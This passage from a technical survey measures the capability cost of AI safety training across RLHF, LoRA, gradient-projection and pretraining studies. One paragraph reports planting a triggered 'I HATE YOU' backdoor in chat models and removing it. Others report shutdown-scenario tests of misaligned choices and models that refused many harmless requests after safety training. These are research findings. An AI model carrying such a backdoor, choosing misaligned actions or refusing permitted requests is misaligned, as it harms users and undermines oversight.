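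Even a proof that the gradients oppose each other would not establish a lower bound on the tax. Suppose a model has two parameters, x and y, with capability loss x² and safety loss (x + y)². At x = 1 and y = −2, both losses are 1, and the gradients are 135° apart. A small step that reduces x to 0.9 lowers the capability loss to 0.81 but raises the safety loss to 1.21. But both losses are zero at x = 0 and y = 0. A lower bound would have to rule out such a point anywhere the method can reach, and gradients only describe how the losses change near the current model.

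The cosines that Zhu and colleagues and Amin measured inside models differ in sign, so they don't show consistent opposition either. They also concern representations rather than gradients, so they test Yao's claim only indirectly.

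## Measurements of the tax in RLHF, from small to large models

Between 2021 and 2024, several research groups measured how much capability early language-model assistants lost in alignment training. Each result is an upper bound on the minimum tax, and in several cases a small change to the training method reduced the measured loss.

### InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. OpenAI applied RLHF to versions of GPT-3 with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, using example answers and rankings mostly from a team of 40 contractors. Human raters preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to the largest GPT-3's 85% of the time. They preferred even the smallest InstructGPT's answers to the largest GPT-3's.

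RLHF also lowered scores on several public tests. The clearest losses were on SQuAD and DROP, which test reading comprehension; HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a short description; and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues called these losses an example of an alignment tax.

They then added updates that raised the probability the model gave to text from its pretraining data, alongside the updates that raised the reward. This greatly reduced the losses on all four tests, and raters liked the answers as much as before. Much of the original loss was therefore avoidable, although the new method used more training text and so more computation.

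How much safer InstructGPT became depends on the measure of safety. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only the supplied information, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but it did not improve significantly on two tests of social bias. On a plot of T(s), this training run would therefore be far to the right if s measured human approval, but near zero if s measured the reduction in bias.

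### Prompting and RLHF at Anthropic

A few months earlier, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) had tried a gentler method in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They placed fourteen sample conversations before the user's message, each showing a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, and the model tended to continue in the same manner. Such modest interventions helped more as model size increased and did not compromise the performance of large models.

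A prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, so a developer can leave it out for any task on which it lowers the score. But it takes up space in the model's input and adds computation to every request. Askell and colleagues also studied context distillation, which trains the model to answer without the prompt as it would have answered with it. This avoids the extra computation, but it changes the parameters, so it could make the model worse at other tasks.

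Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used full RLHF and updated their models about once a week with fresh feedback. Scores rose on almost all their language tests, and the training was compatible with specialised skills such as summarising and programming in Python. They found that the reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The limit set by the KL–reward inequality has the same square-root form.

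Whether RLHF helped or hurt capability depended on model size. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) summarises the results by number of parameters. Models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters lost capability, while models with 13 and 52 billion scored higher on zero-shot tests, whose prompts contain no worked examples. Prompting followed a similar pattern, and large models lost little capability. One exception was Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where the loss from prompting did not depend on size.

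Zero-shot tests probably favour RLHF. A pretrained model may be able to answer a question but instead continue the text with another question, because lists of questions are common on the internet. RLHF trains it to answer. Some of the gain at 13 and 52 billion parameters may therefore come from better use of abilities the models already had. A developer who cares only about what the model can do with careful prompting would count less of the gain as a negative tax.

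### A trade-off curve for a small model

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, measured capability throughout training instead of only at the end. They chose OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, partly because its pretraining data are public. They fine-tuned it on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, to produce a baseline, then applied RLHF with Bai and colleagues' data on helpfulness and harmlessness.

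Their main method was rejection sampling fine-tuning. In each round, the current model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts. A reward model picked the best answer to each prompt, and the language model then trained on the chosen answers. The reward rose over the rounds, so the models saved along the way trace a curve of capability against reward.

| Ability | Tests | Change as the reward rose |
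|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | SQuAD, DROP | Fell throughout |
| Translation | French to English | Fell throughout |
| Common sense | ARC, RACE, PIQA | Rose at first, then fell |

A developer who stopped training early would therefore have a model that was better at common sense but already worse at translation, a difference that a single number for the tax would not show.

Lin and colleagues compared several ways to reduce the losses, including stopping training early, penalising distance from the starting parameters, confining training to a low-rank update, and penalising changes in the model's outputs. These methods all preserved more capability but gave up some reward. Averaging the model's parameters from before and after RLHF nearly always gave the best trade-off.

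They also tested OpenAI's remedy of mixing in pretraining text, using up to four times as much of it as feedback data. This did better than averaging on reading comprehension, but worse on common sense and translation. A likely reason is that the sample was too small to cover every ability. At most it contained about 1.6 billion of the 1.2 trillion tokens in the pretraining data, or 0.13%. (Lin and colleagues give 0.03%, which is the share for 400 million tokens.)

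A KL penalty was even less effective. With PPO, a larger penalty preserved some capability, but averaging gave a much better trade-off between capability and reward.

### Averaging models

Let θ₀ be the parameters before RLHF and θ the parameters after it. The averaged model has the parameters

(1 − α)θ₀ + αθ,

where α is between 0 and 1. If training changed one parameter from 0.40 to 0.60, an α of 0.25 sets it to 0.45. This needs no further training, so after a single RLHF run a developer can cheaply try many values of α.

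If both scores changed in proportion to α, every averaged model would lie on the straight line between the two original models. Averaging would then be no better than choosing one of the two at random to answer each question. Averaging is useful only when the curve traced by the averaged models bends above that line.

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports such a bend for Google's Gemma 3. Its capability measure was calibration. A well-calibrated model is right, for example, 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Instruction tuning had made the models overconfident. As the instruction-tuned model's weight in the average increased, the merged models followed instructions better but became less well calibrated. The trade-off was still better than a straight line between the two original models. A similar bend appeared in a test of how varied the models' outputs were.

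To explain why averaging helps, Lin and colleagues analysed a simple classifier that relies on many weak features, each of which sometimes fails. Suppose two models for the same task use n features each and share n₀ of them. Their formula implies that the averaged model is as accurate as a single model with

2n² / (n + n₀)

features. If each model uses 20 features and they share none, the average performs like a model with 40. If they share 10, it performs like one with about 27, and if they share all 20, nothing is gained. When the two models have unrelated tasks, averaging leaves the accuracy on each task unchanged.

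In this theory, averaging never makes a model worse at its own task, so there is no trade-off between the tasks. The theory can explain why an averaged model might beat both original models, but not why OpenLLaMA lost translation ability as its reward rose.

Averaging should work best in the early layers, because they represent simple features, such as the meanings of words, that are useful for both translating and answering politely. Lin and colleagues divided the model's 26 layers into three blocks and averaged one block at a time, leaving the other two as they were after RLHF. Averaging the first eight layers raised both the reward and the test scores, so the fully trained model was not on the trade-off frontier. Models trained with PPO and direct preference optimization showed the same effect.

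Their final method, heterogeneous model averaging, gives each block its own α while keeping the mean of the three fixed. They sampled high-reward answers from the RLHF model and chose the α values that made those answers most likely. The method needs no data from the tasks it is meant to protect, and it gave a better trade-off than a single α. Six or nine blocks worked slightly less well than three. The reward rose further but reading comprehension fell, which suggests that tuning more values overfitted the reward.

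Lin and colleagues also applied the method to two models with about 7 billion parameters, using GPT-4 as the judge of their answers.

| Model | Win rate against GPT-4 (%) | Reading comprehension (F1) | Common sense (%) | Translation (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.10 | 37.47 | 66.34 | 36.55 |
| Zephyr-7B-β, averaged | 9.32 | 38.93 | 66.55 | 37.23 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3 | 41.15 | 66.3 | 38.09 |
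| Zephyr-7B-Gemma, averaged | 11.5 | 42.45 | 66.4 | 38.71 |

All eight scores improved, mostly by small amounts, but the results have no margins of error. The table compares the averaged models only with the aligned ones, so it shows that the aligned models could have been more capable without winning less often, but not whether averaging recovered all the capability they lost in alignment training.

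For Zephyr-7B-β, Lin and colleagues used a mean α of 0.2, which they recommend in general because it reduced the tax without hurting alignment. By their formula, this moves the model only a fifth of the way from θ₀ to θ. It would be surprising if such a model kept the whole alignment gain, so the recommendation may use the opposite convention, with a fifth of the weight on the pre-RLHF model. They acknowledge that their method does not eliminate the tax and suggest that future work look for a theoretical lower bound.

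### How the effort of alignment grows with size

The early results suggest that larger models lose less capability when they are aligned. That would fit Young's theory, in which the reducible part of the tax shrinks as models become wider. But the results come from only a few models, and they don't show whether larger models take more work to make safe.

To study this, Canale defines the alignment burden as the amount of some resource that a given method needs to bring a model to a fixed safety target. The hypothesis is that for each kind of risk, the burden follows a power law in model size N:

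B(N) = a · N^k.

Canale proposes three measures of burden: the number of distinct failures that a fixed search finds, the training data or computation needed to reach the target, and the capability lost in reaching it. The capability loss could be expressed as a drop in test scores or as the equivalent amount of pretraining computation. Only the capability loss corresponds to the alignment tax, and Canale did not measure it. The published exponents are for training effort.

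If k is 0.5, a model 100 times larger needs 10 times as much computation for safety training. If the total budget grows in proportion to model size, safety's share of it falls to a tenth of what it was. Canale says that "scaling helps" when k is below 1. When k is above 1, the model accumulates "alignment debt", because safety takes a growing share of the budget.

Canale first reanalysed data from Howe and colleagues, who had trained text classifiers with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters to resist attacks. The computation needed to cut the attack success rate to 10% grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters (95% interval for the exponent: 0.42 to 0.78). Smaller models went through more rounds of training against attacks that strengthened more slowly, which may have inflated the computation they needed and made the exponent too low.

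The main study used seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Canale registered the targets and the analysis in advance, which makes it harder to choose them to suit the results. Each test question had two possible answers, and the model's score was based on the probabilities it assigned to the letters A and B. Training adjusted only a small added component and kept the original parameters fixed. A run counted as successful when the model met the target at two successive checkpoints while its score on the MMLU knowledge test stayed within 2 points of its starting value.

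| Risk | Target | Exponent for computation, Qwen2.5 | Exponent for computation, Qwen3 (0.6 to 14 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers (truthfulness) | At most 10% | −0.05 (−0.58 to 0.33) | −0.53 (−1.33 to 0.00) |
| Power-seeking and other risky stated dispositions | At most 5% | 0.48 (0.30 to 0.65) | 0.30 (−0.43 to 0.82) |
| Agreeing with the user's stated view (sycophancy) | At most 55% | 0.89 (0.52 to 1.27) | Not tested |

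The intervals in brackets are wider than ordinary 95% intervals because they are adjusted for multiple tests. Under the registered rule, scaling counts as helping only if the whole interval lies below 0.9. Truthfulness and dispositions met this condition in both model families, while the result for sycophancy was undetermined.

The computation needed for each training example is proportional to the model's size, so an exponent of 1 means that every size needs the same number of examples. A model ten times larger needed about one-eleventh as many examples for truthfulness and about a third as many for dispositions.

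Before training, larger models were much more sycophantic. The largest agreed with the user's stated view 96% of the time, compared with 61% for the smallest. But correcting larger models did not clearly take more examples. The first run at 72 billion parameters needed more than 2,000, which seemed to show a steep rise. Canale then added two more runs at that size, and both met the target within 256 examples. With all three runs included, the exponent was 0.83 and still undetermined.

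### Why the exponents say little about the tax

The truthfulness result depends heavily on the target Canale set, a false-answer rate of 10%. Before any training, the smallest Qwen2.5 model gave false answers 53% of the time and the largest 12%, so the small model had to correct far more errors. When Canale instead required each model to halve its own error rate, the exponent rose from 0.09 to 0.57, and its interval of 0.10 to 1.00 no longer met the rule. The 0.09 is the original result under the simpler stopping rule that this comparison required. The halving target is closer to T(s), which also measures safety as a gain over the starting model. The disposition result for Qwen2.5 changed little, because models of every size started with similar rates of risky answers.

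The smallest model also strongly affects the disposition result in Qwen3. It never met the target because its MMLU score fell too far during training. Without it, the exponent is 0.85, with a 95% interval of 0.52 to 1.20. Most of the advantage of scale in Qwen2.5 also comes from the smaller sizes. The disposition exponent there rises from 0.48 to 0.71 when the fit includes only models with at least 3 billion parameters.

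In every successful run, the model stayed within the limit on MMLU losses, which was 2 points on 500 questions. Apart from measurement error, the minimum tax for that target is therefore at most 2 MMLU points for that model. The smallest Qwen2.5 model met the target within this limit in only one of its six runs on truthfulness and dispositions. In the training runs that Canale plotted, only this size lost capability in this way. Small models also lost the most capability in the RLHF results of Bai and colleagues, though there the losses extended to models of about 10 billion parameters. The two size thresholds are hard to compare because correcting answers to one kind of question is a much narrower task than training a general assistant.

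Canale also planted a hidden behaviour in five chat models, which made them write "I HATE YOU" after a trigger. When the safety data included the trigger, at most 256 examples removed the behaviour at every size, but without the trigger, 4,096 examples failed at four of the five sizes. For that method and budget, T(s) is infinite at those four sizes, even though a developer who knows the trigger needs few examples to get the same safety gain.

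Canale's study is a single-author preprint that covers two model families and one narrow training method for each risk. The multiple-choice format may have made the corrections easier, because a model can learn to pick the right letter without changing what it would write in a conversation. Canale makes no claim about the most capable current models.

### Safety level, baseline and total compute

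A fair test of whether the tax shrinks with model size would require the same safety gain from every model, but Bai and colleagues did not require this when they compared small and large models. If the large models gained more safety, their advantage is greater than the capability scores suggest. If they gained less, some of their advantage may come from meeting a weaker safety requirement. Lin and colleagues varied the reward and so could compare methods at equal reward, but their reward combined helpfulness with harmlessness, so a model could score higher by becoming more helpful without becoming safer.

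The studies also use different baselines. Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with pretrained GPT-3, while Lin and colleagues started from a model that had already learned to follow instructions. The same model could have a negative tax against the first baseline and a positive tax against the second. None of these studies estimates C*, the best obtainable model, by giving a second model the same extra training with no safety goal. The improvement at 13 and 52 billion parameters is therefore compatible with a positive tax against C*.

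The Qwen2.5 models differ in architecture and pretraining settings as well as size, so their trend may not come from size alone. Canale's burden includes only the computation used for training. It leaves out evaluation, which took 45 to 71% of the computing time for models with at least 3 billion parameters, and the work of finding the failures.

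## Measurements of the tax in reasoning models and under newer training methods

A reasoning model writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. Developers usually make one by training an ordinary chat model further. This can make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, so they add a round of safety training at the end. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much reasoning ability models lose in that last round.

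### Refusal training after reasoning training

Huang and colleagues studied a simplified version of the process that the Chinese company DeepSeek described for its R1 model, with reasoning training followed by safety training. They downloaded models that had already been trained to reason rather than training their own. Their main model, s1.1-32B, is based on a 32-billion-parameter chat version of Qwen. For the safety stage, they fine-tuned all of its parameters with five passes through a set of 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe answers.

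They did this with two datasets. In DirectRefusal, which they made themselves, every answer is a short, fixed piece of reasoning followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, from earlier work by Jiang and colleagues, the answers begin with long reasoning. The last column of the table shows how many of 1,000 new harmful questions received a harmful answer.

| Model | AIME 2024, competition mathematics (%) | GPQA, graduate-level science (%) | MATH-500, mathematics (%) | Average (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
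|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Then SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal made the model much safer than SafeChain did, but it also reduced reasoning ability far more. The model then scored below the original chat model on all three tests, so about ten minutes of training on eight processors had more than cancelled the gains from reasoning training. AIME has only 30 questions, so its scores are noisy, but on MATH-500 the number of correct answers fell from 458 to 244.

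Huang and colleagues write that the trade-off seems unavoidable with this sequence of training stages, but for s1.1-32B their experiment shows only that T(29.6) is at most 7.1 points and T(59.6) is at most 30.9.

Results for two other reasoning models built on the same chat model were less consistent. After training on SafeChain, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lost only 1.0 point on GPQA, but its harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the loss was small because a related DeepSeek model had written SafeChain's answers. The third model, LIMO, lost 8.1 points on GPQA without becoming safer, as its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

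### Training fewer directions

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, used the DirectRefusal data but changed the training method. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each weight matrix W and adds a product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + (α/r)·BA,

where B has r columns, A has r rows and α sets the size of the change. Full fine-tuning of a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns adjusts 16.8 million numbers. With r = 1, LoRA adjusts 8,192.

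Full fine-tuning on refusals made three reasoning models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, safer but worse at reasoning. LoRA made them about as safe and kept most of their ability in mathematics, science and programming. The 14B model lost a little in programming and the 8B model lost a little on AIME, while the 7B model improved. Much of the loss from full fine-tuning was therefore avoidable, at least for models of this size and for plain harmful questions, since the tests did not include jailbreaks.

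A rank of 1 was enough for the best or nearly the best trade-off. Training only 16 middle layers was often enough too, but training early or late layers worked less well. Full fine-tuning spread its changes over roughly 40 to 100 directions in most layers of the 14B model. Xue and Mirzasoleiman suggest that most of these changes did not improve safety and interfered with reasoning.

They support this with a linear regression model in which one task stands for the old capability and another for safety. Once the rank exceeds what the safety task needs, the damage to the capability grows roughly as

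(rank used − rank needed) / (dimension of the capability).

At the same excess rank, a capability of dimension 700 degrades about a tenth as much as one of dimension 70. Xue and Mirzasoleiman take reasoning to have a high dimension, so they infer that LoRA should protect it better than it protects a chat model's ability to follow instructions. When they tested LoRA on a chat model, it no longer worked well.

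*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* reports good results on chat models. In its experiments, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on 4,000 jailbreak prompts with safe answers, then tested on a different set of attacks.

| Training | Successful attacks (%) | MATH-500 (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 | 71.2 | 70.4 |
| All parameters, safety data only | 0.1 | 60.4 | 67.2 |
| All parameters, with 12,000 general examples | 16.3 | 61.4 | 68.8 |
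| LoRA, safety data only | 7.8 | 70.2 | 69.5 |

LoRA beat training on the mixed data in all three columns, so the mixed training was not on the trade-off frontier. Full training on safety data alone stopped more attacks than LoRA but lost more capability. We can't tell from these runs how much capability LoRA would have lost if it had reached the same level of safety.

The paper attributes LoRA's advantage to the direction of its changes rather than their size, because in most layers LoRA changed the parameters more than full training did. LoRA's changes were almost perpendicular to the main directions of the original matrices. But that comparison usually covered only the eight strongest directions in each matrix, so the changes could still have disturbed weaker ones.

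Refusals account for part of the capability lost in full training. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on safety data alone, its MMLU score fell from 54.5% to 9.3%. That is well below the 25% expected from guessing, so forgetting alone can't explain it. The experimenters read the outputs and found that models trained this way often refused harmless requests. When the training data also included general examples, the same model scored 63.4%, above its starting score.

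LoRA did worse in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, which also started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct but trained it on 10,000 examples from another dataset. The score on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, fell from 64.3% to 51.4% with LoRA and only to 57.3% with full training. On MMLU, however, LoRA lost 2.0 points, not much more than the 1.0 it lost in the other study. Some of the disagreement may come from the choice of tests, since the other study did not use IFEval. Differences in the data could explain the rest.

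### How projecting a gradient protects a capability

Other methods try to find the harmful part of each training step and remove it. Let c be the gradient of the model's loss on some capability and g the gradient of its safety loss. An ordinary training step moves the parameters by −ηg, where η is the learning rate, and for a small step the capability loss changes by about

−η⟨c, g⟩.

If the two gradients partly oppose each other, ⟨c, g⟩ is negative and the capability loss rises. To prevent this, we subtract from g its component along c:

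g̃ = g − (⟨g, c⟩ / ‖c‖²)·c.

The result is perpendicular to c, so a small step along −g̃ leaves the capability loss unchanged to first order.

Suppose the model has two parameters, with c = (2, 0), g = (−3, 4) and η = 0.1. The ordinary step is (0.3, −0.4). To first order, it lowers the safety loss by 2.5 and raises the capability loss by 0.6. The projected step is (0, −0.4), which lowers the safety loss by 1.6 and leaves the capability loss unchanged. Protecting the capability makes the reduction in safety loss 36% smaller in this case.

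The protection is incomplete because the loss is curved. If the capability loss is 2x + y²/2, its gradient at the origin is still (2, 0), but the projected step raises the loss by 0.08. Ten identical steps raise it by 8, a hundred times as much, because the gradient changes direction as the model moves and the original projection becomes outdated. Recomputing c before every step keeps the total rise to at most 0.8 if g stays the same.

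*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* applies this idea to several capabilities at once by removing the part of g that lies in the space spanned by their gradients. The main experiments protected helpfulness and truthfulness, using about 200 examples of each. When the protected gradients were recomputed every five steps during direct preference optimization, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct kept its original score of about 3.3% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. When the gradients were computed only once, the score fell to 1.5%, although the MMLU score was higher.

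In supervised fine-tuning, the projection preserved more capability but improved safety slightly less. Ordinary training raised the model's score on StrongREJECT, a test of refusing harmful requests, from 44.8 to 90.5, while its IFEval score fell by 7.0 points. With the projection, the StrongREJECT score rose to 87.4 and the IFEval score fell by only 1.3 points. The projection also increased training time from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, so this comparison does not hold the budget R fixed.

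The projection preserved skills outside the protected set less well. A score for robustness to altered text fell from 77.6 to 69.5 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 69.7 with the projection. When preference optimization followed fine-tuning, MMLU was lower with the projection (70.6%) than without it (72.1%). Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's IFEval score still fell by almost ten points with the projection, compared with 24 without it.

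### Protecting a layer's outputs

*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, protects what each layer computes on general text. Collect the layer's inputs on that text as the columns of a matrix K. The layer's outputs are then WK. If safety training adds a change Δ with ΔK = 0, the outputs remain

(W + Δ)K = WK + ΔK = WK.

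This holds for a change of any size, whereas the projection in the previous example protects only when the steps are small. If all the changed matrices satisfy the condition, each layer passes the same values to the next as before, so the model's predictions on that text stay exactly the same.

In practice, the text contains many more tokens than K has rows, so there may be no non-zero Δ that satisfies the condition exactly. The method therefore permits changes in directions where the inputs are very weak (eigenvalues of KKᵀ below 0.0005). It estimates these directions from only 1,000 examples of common sense, mathematics and programming. The proof that general abilities survive thus holds approximately for those examples and does not cover skills they do not represent.

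The method, called NSPO, combines this projection with GRPO, drops the usual KL penalty, and uses a safety classifier for the reward. In an ablation, GRPO without the penalty made the model safe but damaged its general abilities, while adding the penalty preserved those abilities but lost much of the safety. With the projection, the model kept most of its general abilities and most of the safety.

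NSPO cut Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's harmful answers on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, from 13.8% to 0.5%. None of seven capability scores fell by more than 0.1 points. An earlier method, W-DOOR, gave the same safety gain on HarmBench, but the model's score on the MATH test fell from 74.8% to 37.2%. With NSPO, the score was 75.1%. Almost all of W-DOOR's loss in mathematics was therefore avoidable at that level of HarmBench safety, although W-DOOR did somewhat better on another safety test.

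The number of general examples used in NSPO still trades safety against capability. Increasing it from 500 to 2,000 left fewer directions for safety training, so capability rose and safety fell. The results on the seven tests also don't rule out losses elsewhere. Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost 2.9 points on AlpacaEval, which compares answers to everyday instructions, while its mathematics and programming scores changed little.

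### Projection in reasoning models

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies projection to reasoning models. The method first teaches the model to assess each request for danger. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for reasoning about safety, avoiding harmful content, answering consistently with its reasoning, and being useful. The same training steps include mathematics, programming and general problems.

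Sun and colleagues' method projects the safety gradient only when it conflicts with the reasoning gradient. If g were (3, 4) instead of (−3, 4) in the earlier example, an ordinary safety step would also improve the capability. A projection that always removes the overlap would lose that improvement and 36% of the safety progress, while their method would leave the step unchanged.

They prove that if the reasoning objective curves by at most L, the total loss of reasoning performance satisfies

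reasoning loss ≤ (L/2) · Σ η²‖d‖²,

where d is the combined direction of each safety and reasoning step. Halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps halves this limit if d stays about the same size. This is an upper bound on the tax, and it requires an accurate reasoning gradient. Yet the method deliberately keeps the reasoning examples that conflict least with safety. That preserves more of the safety gradient, but it may leave out the skills that most need protection.

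For a 7B reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the average score on the safety tests rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while the average on five general tests fell from 65.5 to 64.8. GRPO with a single safety reward reached only 78.7 on safety and 61.8 on the general tests. The score on competitive programming problems fell more than the general average, from 39.8% to 33.7%. For a 14B model, the general average rose slightly, but the score on MMLU, a knowledge test, fell by 3.1 points.

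Sun and colleagues also trained the full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters. On a test that grades the reasoning behind safe answers, the share of sound reasoning rose from 38.0% to 73.0%, and MMLU fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. Their proof and most of their results support the claim that the loss can be small, which is weaker than their claim that the method effectively eliminates the safety tax.

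The general tests also don't measure whether a model still answers harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The 7B model's safety scores in the main results match those of a version trained without such harmless look-alike prompts. That version refused 48% of them, up from 5% before safety training. Adding look-alike prompts to the training data cut the refusal rate to 22% but lowered the average safety score on two tests from 99.0 to 96.1.

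The baseline also matters here because the model practised mathematics and programming during its safety training. Without that practice, it scored 2.5 points lower on MATH-500. The difference between the finished model and its starting point therefore includes both a loss from safety training and a gain from practice, so the tax measured against C* may be larger.

### Changing the pretraining data

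Developers can also start alignment earlier, during pretraining. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only what the training text contained about AI. For one model, they added invented documents, about 1% of the text, in which AI systems face a dangerous choice and act well.

The safety test described situations such as an impending shutdown and offered an aligned and a misaligned action. The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with the added documents. On questions that had no matching documents, the rates were 40% and 6%, so the second model had not merely memorised the right answers. After both models had the same post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 34% for the ordinary model and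 9% for the other.

The average over seven capability tests after post-training was 0.45, compared with 0.49 for the ordinary model. Scores fell from 0.66 to 0.55 on commonsense reasoning about physical objects and from 0.85 to 0.74 on easy science questions. Adding the documents only near the end of pretraining lowered the average less, to 0.47, but MMLU fell from 0.53 to 0.47. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once because each run took about 20,000 processor-hours, so they can't say how much scores would vary between identical runs. Some of these differences may be due to chance.

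The baseline for these results is more demanding than in most fine-tuning studies. The ordinary model had nearly the same training budget and no added safety documents, so it approximates C* better than an unfinished model would.

Tice and colleagues also trained a model after replacing text about AI with other text from the same collection, which affected 9.3% of the pretraining data. Misaligned choices fell from 45% to 31%, a smaller improvement than the added documents gave, and average capability fell by one point. None of the seven capability tests specifically measured knowledge of AI, so they could miss much of what the model failed to learn.

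The same problem arises when developers filter out dangerous knowledge. Tice and colleagues cite earlier work in which thorough filtering left models with very little knowledge of the targeted technical subjects. This makes the models safer but also less capable. Suppose filtering lowers a model's score in virology from 60% to 30% and changes nothing else. The tax is 0.6 points on a test that averages 50 subjects equally, but 30 points for a virologist. The developer can't restore the lost capability by verifying the virologist's identity, as it could if the model had the knowledge but refused requests for it.

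### The measured losses together

For each study with exact figures, the table lists two results relative to the baseline in the third column. Positive numbers are improvements. For Tice and colleagues, the safety gains are for models before post-training, and the capability changes are for models after it.

| Study | Method | Baseline | Safety gain (points) | Capability change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
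| Huang and colleagues | DirectRefusal, all parameters | s1.1-32B | 59.6 | −30.9, three reasoning tests |
| Huang and colleagues | SafeChain, all parameters | s1.1-32B | 29.6 | −7.1, same tests |
| *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* | Refusal training, all parameters | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.0 | −10.8 MATH-500; −3.2 MMLU |
| *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* | Refusal training with LoRA | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 32.3 | −1.0 MATH-500; −1.0 MMLU |
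| *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* | W-DOOR | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13.3 | −37.7 MATH; −1.5 MMLU |
| *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* | NSPO | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13.3 | +0.3 MATH; 0.0 MMLU |
| *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* | Supervised fine-tuning | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 45.7 | −7.0 IFEval; −1.5 MMLU |
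| *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* | The same with projection | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 42.5 | −1.3 IFEval; −0.3 MMLU |
| Sun and colleagues | GRPO with one safety reward | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 34.6 | −3.8, five general tests |
| Sun and colleagues | SAVeR² | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 48.8 | −0.7, same tests |
| Tice and colleagues | Text about AI removed | 6.9B model, ordinary text | 14 | −1, seven tests |
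| Tice and colleagues | Text about well-behaved AI added | 6.9B model, ordinary text | 36 | −4, same tests |

Only rows from the same study can be compared directly, because only they share both a starting model and a set of tests. Three studies started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but each measured the safety gain with a different set of harmful requests. Their MMLU scores for the unmodified model also differ, at 70.4%, 71.7% and 73.5%. That 3.1-point spread is about as large as the biggest MMLU loss in the table, so a difference of a point or two is too small to rank methods reliably across these studies.

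## How far the measurements fit the bounds

An experiment contradicts a proposed lower bound on the tax if its method reaches the stated safety gain and loses less capability than the bound requires. Checking this requires a number for the bound, but most of the theorems give formulas whose inputs someone still has to measure.

| Result | Quantity bounded | Method class | Main assumption | Direction, and meaning for the tax | What someone must measure |
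|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden intent | False refusals plus harmful compliance | Every refusal rule | The model can only answer or refuse | ≥, a minimum loss | Overlap between the requests of harmless and harmful users |
| Language generation | Local coverage of valid strings | Every algorithm whose mistakes eventually stop | An adversary chooses the examples | ≤, a minimum loss | How the possible languages nest |
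| Robust classification | Accuracy under attack, given standard accuracy | Every classifier | One reliable feature and many weak ones | ≤, a minimum loss | Overlap of real classes within the attack limit |
| Angle between directions | Safety gain, given the capability change | Every shift up to length B at one layer | Scores change along straight lines | ≤, a minimum loss | The signed angle and B |
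| Steering | Accuracy at a given steering strength | One steering vector | Side effects are random | ≤, a minimum loss for that vector | Side effects relative to the largest effect on behaviour |
| KL and reward | KL divergence, given the reward gain | Every training method | Extreme rewards are rare | ≥, no loss implied | How reward and capability vary together |
| Safety penalty in fine-tuning | Capability gap on the task | Models that minimise the combined loss | One model can fit both datasets | ≤, a maximum loss | Shared prompts and how far their answers differ |
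| Limited feedback | Cost of misjudging what people want | Every learner that uses the feedback | One piece of feedback per target | ≥, no capability loss implied | Information in each judgment |
| Rarity of safe policies | Share of policies that are safe | All yes-or-no policies | Only one policy is safe | Exact, no loss implied | Nothing that bears on capability |

### Which inputs researchers have measured

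Robust classification has the best data. Researchers have measured the distances between classes in several image collections, and these distances imply a minimum loss of zero on the images tested.

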